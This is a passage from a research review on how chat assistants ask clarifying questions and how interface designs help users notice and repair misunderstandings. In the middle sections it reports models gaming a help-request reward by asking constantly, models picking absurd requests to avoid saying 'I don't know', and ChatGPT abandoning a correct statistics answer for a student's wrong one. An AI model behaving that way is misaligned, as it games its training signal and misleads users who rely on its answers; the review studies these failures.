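3. The assistant, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, asks one question for each hidden detail. A simulated user who has the full description answers only what the assistant asks.
4. The assistant writes a final description, and a judge model checks which hidden details it contains. The share it recovered is the reward.
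5. The assistant repeats the exercise 32 times for each request, and training reinforces the attempts that did better than the average of the 32.

One request describes a yellow caution sign on a pole but leaves out eight details, including the horse and buggy on the sign. An attempt that recovers six of the eight scores 0.75, and asking questions does not in itself add to the score. If the 32 attempts average 0.5, training reinforces everything the model wrote in the 0.75 attempt in proportion to the difference, 0.25. Details that are easy to guess raise the average as well as the individual score, so they give an attempt little advantage.

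With a simulated user who answered every question, the trained model recovered 78% of the hidden details, compared with 28% before training. When it could not ask questions, it recovered 14%, about the same as the untrained model's 15%, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses.

The training always fixed the number of questions, so the model never practised deciding when to stop. When it could decide for itself, it usually stopped too early, and the share of details it recovered fell by about 7 to 13 percentage points. Another version was trained with simulated users who could run out of patience, but it did no better with impatient users than the version trained with patient ones.

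The researchers then tested the model with people, having published their plan in advance. In each round, a participant looked at a photo, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they wished, up to 15. An image generator then made a picture from the assistant's final description. The analysis covers 76 people and 456 rounds, half with the trained model and half with the untrained one. The researchers excluded three other people for finishing too quickly, using a slightly looser rule than the one in their plan.

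Software scored how similar each result was to the original, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The first two rows show how much the score rose from the participant's first request to the end of the round.

| Average per round | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in similarity: text to full description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity: generated image to photo | 0.009 | 0.016 |
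| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 8 min 54 s | 7 min 20 s |

The trained model roughly doubled the gains with about two fewer questions. Adjusted for the choice of photo, the estimated reduction was 2.3 questions (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 2.8). For the same photo and number of questions, the trained model's advantage was 0.034 for the text (0.016 to 0.052) and 0.014 for the image (0.005 to 0.024).

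The changes are small on the similarity scale, and no person judged whether the pictures looked better. By another measure, which compared the text with the photo itself, the assistant's final description matched slightly less well than the participant's first request. This happened with both models, though less with the trained one. The researchers suspect that the measure is sensitive to text length.

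The trained model's questions were about 21 words longer and much broader. It tended to ask what the background should include, while the untrained model asked what colour the lanterns were. People gave longer answers in fewer turns, as Clark and Brennan would expect when people type. Some of the time saved may have been waiting time, because the trained model generated about half as much text, including its hidden reasoning.

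Broad questions suited this task because participants had the photo in front of them and could describe whatever they saw. Such questions may work less well for people who are still deciding what they want. The experiment also compared the trained model only with its untrained version, not with a leading commercial model or one that asked no questions.

### Rewarding requests for help

Training can go badly wrong if a model is rewarded just for asking. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested models that handle images on pictures that were hard to make out, such as one of an object hidden behind blocks. The model could name the object, give up, or ask for help, such as by asking the user to move the blocks. On average, 22 models identified 80% of the objects in clear pictures but fewer than 20% when they had to ask for help first.

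The researchers then trained two small models. A correct answer earned 1 point, a suitable request for help earned *r* points, and anything else earned nothing. If a model has a probability *p* of answering correctly, answering earns *p* points on average and a suitable request always earns *r*, so the model should answer only when *p* is greater than *r*. With *r* at 0.5, it should ask for help whenever *p* is below 0.5. With *r* at 1, answering never earns more than a suitable request.

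The table shows results for one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on video clips where it could request an earlier or later frame.

| Reward for a suitable request | Correct answers | Requests per clip |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.4% | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 52.8% | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 55.6% | 1.7 |
| 1 | 5.4% | 18.6 |

With equal rewards, the model kept asking until it ran out of turns and seldom answered. The other model, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, still answered under equal rewards, getting 58% of the same clips right and making 4.3 requests per clip. Equal rewards therefore give models an incentive to ask constantly, but not every model learns to do so.

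The underlying problem is that the model received its points immediately, whether or not the help led to a right answer. In M R and colleagues' method, a useless question earns nothing. CollabLLM falls between the two because its judge gives credit for engaging the user, which may be partly why it asked needless questions.

A high rate of requests for help can also be misleading in models without this training. De Min and colleagues replaced the suitable requests with absurd ones, such as asking to rewind the video when the picture was a sketch. Some of the models that had asked for help most often also chose the absurd requests. They had been making requests to avoid answering "I don't know" rather than working out what would help.

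### Using the reply

Models trained to ask clarifying questions may still misuse the replies. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, fine-tuned two small models on conversations about company finances, some of which called for a clarifying question. The models almost never asked before training, but afterwards they asked for clarification on 68% and 71% of the ambiguous questions and still answered nearly all of the clear ones directly. However, when they correctly asked for clarification, their final answers were right only 28% and 18% of the time.

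Su and Healey conclude that the main weakness is now understanding the user's reply. But some of these conversations may have failed before the user replied. A model got credit for asking even if it asked about the wrong thing, and the simulated user then replied only that the question was irrelevant. Many answers also required a calculation from a table, which a small model can get wrong even with all the facts. The results don't show how much each problem contributed.

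Zhang and colleagues had avoided part of this difficulty by training one model to ask and another to answer. When they merged the two models, F1 fell by 2 to 4 points but stayed well above the score for answering directly.

### How realistic the simulated user must be

Training with a simulated user may make a model better at responding to the simulator without making it better at helping people. Suh, Raj and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (May 2026) by training copies of one small assistant and varying only the simulator. Some copies trained with a language model instructed to play a user. Such models tend to write tidy, cooperative messages, while people skip steps, reword things confusingly and get annoyed. Another copy trained with a simulator that the researchers had fine-tuned on real users' messages from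 WildChat.

In the user study, 283 people wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements. At each turn, they saw replies from two assistants and picked the better one. The assistant trained with the basic role-playing simulator won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with role-play. Using a larger model as the simulator reliably helped only when that model was fine-tuned.

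The researchers also trained an assistant the ordinary way, on single replies in real conversations. On WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests, it won 57% to 63% of comparisons against each assistant trained with a role-playing simulator, and tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. In simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100 higher than the one trained on single replies, whichever simulator played the user.

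Multi-turn training therefore consistently matched or beat single-turn training only when the simulated user was human-like enough. However, no people took part in this comparison, and WildBench grades only one reply per conversation, which favours the assistant trained on single replies.

CollabLLM and M R and colleagues' method both helped real people despite using role-playing simulators. The simulated user in M R and colleagues' training only had to report what was in a picture, which may not require much realism. CollabLLM's success is harder to explain, because Suh and colleagues based their user study on its design. But Suh and colleagues used a different reward and a smaller assistant. Their participants also had to choose between replies before seeing what a question would lead to, as raters do in ordinary preference training.

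### Use in commercial models

Companies can readily try these methods. Microsoft's *CollabLLM*, a post on the company's website, describes the method its researchers helped develop, and verl's *Recipe* packages it for users of verl, a software library for training language models. Neither source shows that any company trains a commercial chat model this way. The newest commercial models score much higher on HiL-Bench, which could be due to similar training or to general improvements in the models.

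Nearly all the models trained in these experiments had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and most of them seldom asked useful questions before training. A leading commercial model might gain less, because it may already ask better questions when instructed to.

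## Does the chat interface discourage users from correcting misunderstandings?

The chat interface probably discourages corrections to some extent. In an experiment with a single chatbot, people tried to clear up fewer misunderstandings when they typed to it on a screen than when a person spoke its words to them. But users of current chat models often correct the problems they notice. The bigger obstacle may be that a long, polished reply gives them little reason to suspect a misunderstanding.

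### The same chatbot on a screen and in person

Users may leave a misunderstanding uncorrected for reasons unrelated to the interface. They may expect a machine to handle corrections badly, or their last correction may have had no effect. To isolate the interface's effect, researchers have to vary the interface while keeping the chatbot the same.

In *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, Corti and Gillespie (2016) had participants talk with Cleverbot, an early chatbot built for casual conversation. Half typed to Cleverbot and read its replies on a screen. The other half sat across a table from a person who heard the replies through an earpiece and repeated them aloud. In each half, some participants knew in advance that the words came from a chatbot and some did not.

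People were less likely to try to correct a misunderstanding when they communicated through a screen, or when they knew they were dealing with a machine. They tried hardest to reach an understanding when they faced a person and assumed the words were that person's own. Today's chat products combine the two conditions that discouraged correction.

The London School of Economics summary *Altercations with A.I. or correcting a chat bot* attributes the result to what people believed about their partner and states that the presence of a person made no difference. But Corti and Gillespie report in the abstract of the published article that both mattered, and the article is the better authority.

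Some of the screen's apparent effect may, however, have come from participants' belief that they were talking to a chatbot. Cleverbot's replies were often strange, and participants who had not been told about it were probably more likely to guess that a chatbot was involved when they were at a screen than when a person was in front of them. The comparison also changed several things at once, because the people at the table could speak instead of typing and could see a face. Clark and Brennan would expect typing alone to reduce repair, since each correction takes more effort. Finally, users of current models have more reason to fix misunderstandings than participants chatting with Cleverbot did, because a misunderstanding can now cause errors in a contract or a computer program.

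*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a newer experiment in which an AI helper told a person which patterned pieces to place. Only some pairs shared a view of the work. Clarifications and repairs were rarer in pairs without a shared view and became rarer still over time, although the researchers had expected these pairs to ask and correct more to make up for what they could not see. This fits Abbaschian's argument that each step away from face-to-face conversation removes something people use to notice and repair misunderstandings.

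The model also contributed to the decline. It often failed to clarify an instruction even when asked, so people may have stopped asking because it didn't help. Something similar happened in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026), which compared human and AI partners rather than interfaces. People had to work out which items their partner was describing. Some of those with an AI partner began by asking clarifying questions, then seemed to decide that the AI could not answer them properly and gave up. If a log shows a user accepting vague instructions without question, the reason could therefore be the interface, the user's beliefs about machines or a few unhelpful replies earlier.

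### Putting a correction into words

Most chat products have a single text box, which suits corrections that are easy to put into words, such as "I meant the animal". It works less well when users can tell that something is wrong but can't describe it, or don't notice the problem at all.

*Repair as Representational Work* (Sato, 2026) examines 18 public accounts of people trying to fix what an AI had produced, most of them about software. The founder of a company that makes design tools tried six written prompts without getting the screen layout he wanted. He then attached a sketch and got a satisfactory result within two attempts. The text box was poorly suited to describing columns and menus, but the product also let him attach a picture.

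Another difficulty is that an open text box makes "still broken" the easiest correction to send, even for a professional. A development manager's published log shows that he sent nine messages in a row about one fault, a list item that lost its selection when the user clicked elsewhere. In seven he briefly reported that the fault was still there, in one he described when it happened, and in the last he reported that it was fixed.

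Sato finds that corrections tended to work when they stated a clear pass-or-fail condition for the next version, such as a request for a test to prove that a fault was gone. A pasted error message did not state such a condition. The evidence is thin, because people wrote most of the accounts afterwards and the analysts knew how each attempt had turned out. It is also hard to identify what fixed a problem. In the log, the fault disappeared three turns after the only specific description, and the message just before the fix contained nothing new.

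### Replies that look finished

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) provides observational evidence on when people question a reply. It covers 9,830 multi-turn conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. About 12% produced an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. The table shows how much more or less common certain behaviours were in the conversations that produced an artifact.

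| What the user did | Difference in conversations with an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several turns | +9.7 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Asked the model to explain its reasoning | −3.1 |

People who were making something gave Claude more direction but were less likely to question what it produced. They also refined the work more than other users did, so their conversations do not seem to have been too short for questions. Across the whole sample, users who refined Claude's work were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning as those who did not.

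Anthropic suggests that people may treat work that looks finished as if it were finished. It also offers two less worrying explanations, that facts may matter less in these tasks, as when someone designs a web page, or that people may check the result elsewhere. For example, someone who runs a program has tested it more thoroughly than someone who asks Claude to explain it, but only the second would count as questioning the reply. The figures are correlations and can't distinguish between these explanations.

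An experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, comes closer to showing cause and effect by varying the answers 308 people saw to objective questions. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the answer, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers that came with sources or with an explanation that contradicted itself. Supporting detail can therefore make a wrong answer more persuasive unless it gives the reader something to check. However, the experiment measured whether people accepted factual errors, and they might notice more quickly when a reply answers a different question from the one they asked.

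Readers are less likely to notice a misunderstanding when the reply answers nearly the right question. For example, a model drafting a tenant's letter to the landlord may assume that the lease has a fixed term and mention this in the fourth paragraph, in the same type as everything else. The tenant can correct the assumption in a few words but has to find it first. A clear statement in the right place can help. When Poelitz and colleagues required a model to name the exact puzzle piece it had placed, people accepted far fewer wrong moves.

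In software, the assumption may not appear in the reply. One of Sato's cases is a woman with no programming experience who asked an AI to add an email service to her application. The AI also added a second login system she hadn't requested, which clashed with the existing one. She couldn't read the code well enough to see the addition, and she ended up rebuilding the project. A better text box would not have helped her, because she didn't know there was anything to correct.

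### Buttons, disclaimers and voice

Many chat products have a button that regenerates a reply with one click, which is useful when the first reply contained a chance mistake. But clicking it gives the model no information about what went wrong, so as a way to start a repair it resembles "Huh?", the weakest form in Schegloff and colleagues' recordings. If the model misread a question about a mole as one about skin, the next reply may well be about skin too.

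Editing an earlier message gives the model better information. *Mutable Transcripts* (Barry and Hines, 2026) describes two common designs for this. Gemini and Duck.ai let users edit only their latest message, while ChatGPT and Claude let them edit any earlier message, which starts a new branch of the conversation there.

Suppose a user realises at the tenth message that the third was misleading. With the second design, the user can edit the third message, but the new branch omits all the work that followed. Editing therefore works best when the user notices the problem straight away and has little work to lose. A correction in an eleventh message would keep the work but also leave the old misunderstanding in the transcript, where it can distort later answers. Barry and Hines built a prototype meant to avoid this choice.

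Some products also suggest follow-up questions under a reply. The user can continue with one tap but usually has to type a correction. A relevant response counts as acceptance, so a user who meant the animal but taps "How long does removal take?" under a reply about skin moles has in effect confirmed the wrong subject. The same feature could help if one suggestion were "I meant the animal". This argument is based on how people establish shared understanding in conversation, not on a test of the buttons.

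General disclaimers may do more good than the studies of warnings described earlier suggest. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer two difficult logic questions and estimate the contents of jars in two photographs. Participants answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o that might be wrong, and answered again. Some saw a disclaimer with the advice.

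Bo and colleagues also tested two other methods, highlighting the uncertain parts of the advice and leaving out the direct answer. All three methods tended to reduce reliance on good advice as well as bad. Only the disclaimer improved people's judgement of when to rely on the model, and only on the logic questions. Ordinary chat users would probably benefit less, because the participants had already worked out their own answer to compare with the advice and saw the disclaimer only four times.

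A user can correct a model by voice in a word or two. But the software may mishear, and the user has nothing to reread unless the product also shows a transcript. *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (2025) argues that speech therefore needs an excellent repair mechanism. In its example, a user asks to transfer 50 euros to Robert and then says "No 40". The software must change the first payment instead of making a second one, so its commands need a setting that distinguishes corrections from new requests.

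The same mechanism should work when the software mishears "Robert" as "Robin" and the user says "No to Robert". This is a design argument rather than a test with users. Corti and Gillespie's results don't show whether voice alone encourages correction, because their spoken condition also added a human face.

### How often people object

For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. According to its labels, something had gone wrong in 63% of them, and in 79% of these failures the user gave no sign of a problem. Sometimes the model's reply addressed a different goal from the user's but was plausible enough that the mismatch never came up in the conversation.

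The 79% figure overstates how often people leave a problem uncorrected, because most of the conversations contained only one user message. Someone who leaves after the first reply sends no further message that could contain an objection, but may have reworded the request in a new conversation. Among conversations with more than one user message, the figure was 50%.

Potts and Sudhof had newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 of the single-message requests again. These models failed much less often, but the vast majority of their failures were still invisible. That high share was almost inevitable, because no user saw the new replies and so nobody could object to them.

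*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from real conversations with newer models. It used summaries produced by Anthropic's software to analyse 249,834 conversations on Claude's website from April and May 2026. About half of the conversations contained friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress. Users actively tried to deal with it in 78.7% of those conversations. Half of the conversations with friction included a direct repair, such as correcting the model or supplying missing information, and 22% included a reworded request.

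Vague requests contributed to much of the friction. In 42% of the conversations with friction, the user left something out and the model then misread the request. In another 19%, the missing detail alone caused the friction. Together, these two groups make up about 30% of all the conversations in the study. A good clarifying question might have prevented some of this friction, although Shao and colleagues also counted some clarifying exchanges as friction.

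The two studies may seem to conflict because they measure different things. Potts and Sudhof count wrong answers that the user never noticed as failures. Friction is easiest to detect when the user reacts to it, so the 78.7% figure probably omits many of these errors and makes users look more vigilant than they are. It also includes users who pressed Claude to drop a refusal, which is an active response but not always a repair. Together, the results suggest that users usually respond to visible problems but often miss less visible ones.

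People also take more care when more is at stake. In Shao and colleagues' data, users took Claude's output without changes in 21% of the least important tasks and 13% of the most important ones. Conversations about the most important tasks were nearly twice as long, at 12.4 turns compared with 6.5, though some of the extra length may be because those tasks were harder.

### What happens after an objection

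Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, studied the chat histories of 36 American undergraduates from December 2022 to January 2024. When ChatGPT marked three statements as true but gave the total as two, one student asked, "isn't that 3 statements you said were true", and ChatGPT apologised and corrected the total.

Other corrections failed because of how ChatGPT responded, not because the interface got in the way. In one session of 141 turns, a student kept insisting on a wrong answer to a statistics question, and ChatGPT changed its answer three times before settling on the student's. Later, it rejected a valid line of code, and when the student said the line was correct, ChatGPT responded as if the student had praised it.

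Ammari and colleagues also looked for behaviour that predicted students' ChatGPT use the following week. An increase of one standard deviation in ChatGPT's apologies was associated with about 31 more messages, and the same increase in students' reworded or corrected prompts with about 13 fewer. The researchers conclude that students value ChatGPT acknowledging and repairing a breakdown, and that they leave when they have to do all the repair themselves.

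These associations don't show that apologies bring students back. ChatGPT often apologised because a student had objected, so students who received many apologies in a week were also engaged enough to argue. The week was probably busy in general, perhaps because they were in the middle of an assignment. In a second analysis, students who received more wrong or inconsistent answers kept using ChatGPT for longer, which makes the associations harder to interpret. However, that analysis used 23 predictors for only 36 students, which is too many to give reliable results.

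### Why correcting a model may be easier than correcting a person

People soften their corrections of each other, but users don't need to consider a chat model's feelings in the same way. One of the students wrote to ChatGPT, "You're wrong, fix it immediately", which few would say to a tutor. Users can also admit that they didn't understand, ask for a simpler version or change their minds repeatedly without looking foolish.

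Direct objections seem to work well with current models. Shao and colleagues counted friction as productive if it led to clarification, a better result or learning. It was productive in 81.5% of cases where users challenged Claude's reasoning, 80.3% where they asked for something simpler and 76.8% where they corrected a factual error, but less often where they merely reworded their request. The results show that many users object and reach a productive outcome. The differences don't prove that challenging a model causes better results, because people who spot a flaw in its reasoning may know more about the subject.

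The lack of social pressure also makes it easier to give up. Users can close a chat window in the middle of a misunderstanding without seeming rude, as they would if they walked away from a colleague. This may be why Corti and Gillespie's participants made less effort when they knew they were talking to a machine, even though they had less reason to be polite. Whether users correct a misunderstanding or give up probably depends on how much they need the answer.

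Editing a message has no real equivalent in spoken conversation. A speaker can say "No, I meant the roads", but the listener will still remember the first version. A chat user can change the original message and get a reply that the mistake has not influenced. The user can also compare the two branches, or test a doubtful correction in one without disturbing the other.

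## Which interface designs help users notice and repair misunderstandings?

Clickable lists of possible meanings are the best-supported design so far. In a 2026 test with a simulated user, they led to correct results about as often as typed questions did, for roughly half the effort. However, few experiments on any design have counted the misunderstandings people catch, and people may like a design less if it makes them check more carefully.

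### Choosing a meaning before the answer

An open question such as "What would you like for dinner?" allows an answer that nobody planned for, while a closed one ("chicken, fish or vegetables?") offers only what the kitchen can provide but saves the diner from having to think of the options. *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* points out that closed questions become overwhelming when there are too many options, so designers must choose between a simple screen and one that covers rare needs. For example, most banking apps have no option to send 40 euros to each of two people at once, although this is easy to ask for in words.

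*ARCS* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a panel of closed questions for people who search databases in ordinary language. One example request is "Report the total revenue for each nation in 1995." Revenue could be before or after discounts, and could include or exclude returned goods. The nation could be the customer's or the supplier's, and the year could refer to any of four dates, such as the order date. Listing every complete meaning would take 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 entries, but the panel shows four separate choices with ten options in total. It shows a slider for vague words such as "high", and users can dismiss a choice that doesn't apply.

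Hu and colleagues compared this panel with other designs on 311 tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the database queries, and another language model played a user who knew the intended meaning. The effort score is the number of tokens the simulated user wrote plus a tenth of the number it read.

| How the user clarified the question | Correct results | Effort score |
|---|---|---|
| Typed answers, no limit on questions | 43.7% | 34 |
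| Typed answers, at most three questions | 39.6% | 27 |
| Typed answers, at most one question | 31.5% | 20 |
| List of complete meanings | 28.9% | 39 |
| Panel with a choice for each unclear phrase | 42.4% | 18 |

The panel led to correct results on only four fewer tasks than unlimited typed questions did. Some of the saving in effort comes from how effort was scored, because a click requires almost no writing and the score leaves out the time a person would spend comparing options.

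Eight people who regularly work with data then tried both versions. On a scale from 1 to 7, they reported less effort (2.6 versus 3.5) and less frustration (2.0 versus 2.9) with the panel than with typed questions. Their confidence in the results hardly differed. The sample is tiny, and the ratings don't measure whether anyone caught more misunderstandings.

A panel can only offer meanings that the model has found. The table shows how four models did on the same tasks.

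| Model | Listed every real ambiguity | Listed these and nothing else | Correct result using its own panel | Correct result when told the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 59% | 0% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 41% | 9% | 52% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26% | 14% | 44% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23% | 8% | 39% | 68% |

GPT-6 Sol wrote better queries than GPT-5 when it knew what the user meant, but did worse overall because it missed more ambiguities. Whenever GPT-5 found every ambiguity, it also listed something unnecessary. Common mistakes across models included offering the same period in two wordings and treating "year" as open-ended when the database covered only two years. The simulated user worked through these extras, but a person might give up or click without reading.

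Some choices, such as whether to round numbers, come up in almost every task. Hu and colleagues fixed these in advance, and a product could similarly let users set them once.

AmbigChat, a 2025 system by Ma and colleagues, arranges possible meanings as a tree. According to *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026), the user resolves the ambiguities step by step before getting an answer. For "Who played Annie?", the user might first choose between stage and screen, and see the film versions only after choosing screen.

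A tree suits choices that depend on each other. It would save little on the revenue question, because someone who picks the supplier's nation still has to make the other three choices. A tree can also hide the branches the user didn't take, so a wrong choice near the top may hide the right meaning.

Layout can matter even when the questions stay the same. *Dialog Policy Learning for Joint Clarification and Active Learning Queries* (2020) reports a pilot in which online workers were asked to describe products and answer questions in a chat-like interface. Very few completed the qualifying task. Many more qualified when each question had its own page. The new layout also required an answer before the worker could continue, so the separate pages may not fully explain the improvement.

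### Asking until a description is precise enough

Holter and colleagues worked on a harder problem, in which users may not know exactly what they mean. Their system, Attrify, has people describe what they look for in essays, such as a clear stance, and turns each description into a small program that scores every essay. To decide whether a description is precise enough, Attrify generates several interpretations of it and estimates how much they differ. If they differ a lot, it asks more questions. Otherwise, it proposes a program that the user can accept, reject or refine.

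In the study, 32 people spent 15 minutes with Attrify and 15 minutes with a chat that could produce the same kind of program but proposed new ones at every step. Their ratings of how well they could express what they meant did not differ significantly between the two, nor did their reported workload. But they ended up with fewer near-duplicate criteria with Attrify (0.8 per person, compared with 2.1 with the chat).

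When asked which system they would choose for a similar task, 12 people said Attrify, 16 said the chat and four had no preference. But 20 of the 28 with a preference picked the system they had used second, so practice may have mattered more than the design.

The questions helped some people work out what they wanted. One participant said that a question "made me carefully search within me". Another said that Attrify got stuck on a point that didn't interest them.

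Further answers also did not reliably make a description more precise, by Attrify's own measure. The estimated range of meanings grew after 46% of answers and shrank after 48%. One participant first described strong reasoning, then added requirements for empirical evidence, peer-reviewed sources and the integration of findings. A human reader would probably find this clearer, but the estimate rose from 39 to 62, perhaps because a program could measure each new requirement in several ways.

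### Question forms in current products

Coding tools already use clickable questions. Verdent's help page, *Clarification Loop*, describes a questionnaire that appears during planning, before the tool writes any code. Users can pick a listed answer, write their own, attach a file, modify, skip or roll back. Claude Code often stops to offer a choice between approaches. Zheng and colleagues also give OpenAI's deep research feature and Anthropic's kit for building agents as examples of products that ask for more information, citing the documentation for both.

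A skip button on a clarifying question lets the user continue without answering, but the tool must then guess the answer. It should display the guess, or the user may assume that skipping left the question undecided.

The questions in Zheng and colleagues' experiment resembled these forms, with two clickable options each. They seem to have worked as intended, because people who answered them asked for changes based on personal preference after 11% of recommendations, compared with 19% for the others. But these people also accepted more errors and felt less need to double-check the plans (5.1 against 5.7 out of 7), even though they did not trust the assistant significantly more.

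Zheng and colleagues suggest that the interface could show which requirements the system has checked and which conclusions rest on assumptions. They warn against simply marking a topic as "covered", because this could strengthen the impression that the topic needs no more attention.

### Showing assumptions and doubts in the answer

A panel of choices can also serve as an editable list of assumptions. The model would fill in the most likely meanings, answer immediately and let the user change the choices afterwards. For example, a line above a letter to a landlord might read "fixed-term lease, formal tone", with a menu for each item. The tenant could then check the assumption about the lease without having to find it in the fourth paragraph. Stating an assumption works about as well as asking a question, but only if the user is likely to notice when the assumption is wrong. Hu and colleagues'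 panel comes close to this design, since a user who changes a choice gets a new result straight away and can compare it with the old one.

People may still approve an assumption without checking what it does. In Holter and colleagues' study, participants saw a short description of how each program worked and, after accepting it, a table of its scores. They accepted about nine in ten programs. When the researchers later ran the programs on 200 essays, 38% of the programs scored more than half the essays zero. 63% of the programs relied on fixed word lists.

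A program that looks for something rare should produce many zeros, so a zero isn't necessarily a mistake. However, an initial inspection also showed that participants had accepted some programs that did not match what they had said they wanted. Holter and colleagues have not established how common these programs were, or whether participants knew about the mismatch when they accepted them.

Another design highlights the passages where a model's confidence is lowest. This helps only if the highlights fall mainly on errors. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, two of them wrong, and the software highlights half of the wrong claims and a tenth of the right ones. On average, it highlights one wrong claim and 1.8 right ones, so nearly two thirds of the highlights are false alarms and the other wrong claim is left unmarked.

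Current models' signals of uncertainty may not help users spot mistakes. GPT-4.1's uncertainty did not indicate which of the moves that Poelitz and colleagues showed to people were wrong, and the highlights that Bo and colleagues tested did not improve people's judgement of when to rely on the model.

Even a highlight in the right place may not lead to a correction. At the end of their experiment, Zheng and colleagues explained each error and asked people whether they had noticed it. The table shows how often people had kept the faulty paragraph.

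| What people said afterwards | Kept the faulty paragraph |
|---|---|
| Noticed the specific error | 24% |
| Suspected a problem | 90% |
| Noticed nothing | 92% |

People may have misremembered, but their answers suggest that they rarely act on a vague suspicion. A coloured background might only make users vaguely suspicious, whereas they can see what to fix from a note such as "delivery takes two weeks, and you need it within one".

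Interfaces may need to flag factual errors more clearly than other mistakes. In a pilot with 21 people, six noticed that a recommendation broke one of the stated requirements, but only one noticed that a statement contradicted its source. Links to sources can help people reject wrong answers, but Zheng and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues found these links could also make people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

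### Changing course after the answer

Editing an early chat message discards the later work. Hu and colleagues' panel avoids this by keeping the user's choices separate from the conversation. If a user realises late that "nation" should mean the supplier's nation, they can change that choice and keep the others. This is easier for a database query, which has a few separate choices, than for a letter, where changing the kind of lease could affect every paragraph.

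Attrify links each program to the answer that led to it, and users can go back and revise earlier decisions. Holter and colleagues asked 32 participants whether they could deal effectively with mismatches between what they meant and what the tool proposed. Sixteen answered "not applicable", apparently because they had seen nothing to correct. A good history makes misunderstandings easier to repair, but only once users have noticed them.

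Undo has the same limitation. The user also still has to explain what went wrong, and undo can't take back an email an agent has sent.

Rost (2026) argues in *Co-Disclosing the Computer* that when a language model builds software as the user works, repair and a record of where each result came from should be permanent parts of that software. In an imagined example, someone writes an email reminding Stephanie to stop at the shop. A small panel offers to add the shopping list they share, with a button to preview it first. Because the offer appears beside the text it would change, the user can easily spot a wrong guess and ignore it. Rost presents this as a design idea, not an experimental result.

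The system can also start the repair itself. In 2019, Ashktorab and colleagues compared people's preferences among eight ways for a chatbot to recover from a breakdown. According to Zheng and colleagues' summary, it helped when the chatbot explained what it had not understood and offered options the user could act on. Recovery then seemed to take less effort, and people had more trust that the chatbot was processing what they said. Options also resemble the stronger repairs in Schegloff and colleagues' recordings.

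These methods depend on the chatbot detecting the breakdown. Older chatbots could often detect one because the user's message matched none of their prepared topics. A current model is more likely to write a fluent answer to the wrong question, and then nothing triggers the repair.

Zheng and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't need such a trigger, though they have not yet tested it. The system would check more carefully the parts of its answer that it had asked the user about, because people accepted more errors there. In the smart lock example, it would compare the delivery date with the deadline before recommending a lock.

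### Deliberate friction

In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested six designs that slow users down on purpose. Each of the 24 participants wrote eight short texts: one with each design, one with an ordinary chatbot and one without AI. They then rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they felt each text was their own. They also tried to recall what they had written and to pick out their own sentences from similar ones.

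The ordinary chatbot scored 2.0 for ownership. The table shows how much each design added to that score, and whether people became significantly better at recognising their own sentences.

| Design | How it works | Added ownership | Better recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elenchus | The model replies only with questions | 2.25 | Yes |
| Think Multiplier | The user writes at least 20 words and gets about half as many back | 1.92 | No |
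| Less is More | The model writes one sentence per turn | 1.38 | Yes |
| Timer Lockout | The reply disappears after 15 seconds until the user reveals it again | 1.21 | No |
| User Echo | The user drafts an answer before seeing the model's reply | 1.04 | No |
| Hold Reveal | The user must hold down four keys to read the reply | 1.00 | No |

The two designs that improved recognition also most directly prevented the model from supplying a finished text, so people had to put the answer together themselves. Holding down four keys also takes effort, but that effort goes into operating the interface. One participant said the designs that hid the reply made them think about the sudden loss of information instead of developing their ideas.

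All six designs increased the workload. Writing a text took about three minutes with the ordinary chatbot and up to six and a half with the added friction. Every design also took longer on average than writing without AI. One participant said of the timer, "I just wrote it myself." To reach the 20-word minimum, one person added strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in text that the model had already written.

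Chen and Gero did not measure whether people caught more errors, and the writing topics required no factual knowledge. The experiment therefore can't show whether people who remember a text better are also more likely to notice what is wrong with it, though they might be.

Asking users to check an answer before accepting it is a milder form of friction. General prompts may achieve little, as with the pop-up warnings in the experiment on political writing. Questions that prompt users to reason about the AI's answer may work better. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Danry and colleagues in which such questions made people better at recognising flawed claims.

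### Do people like the designs that help?

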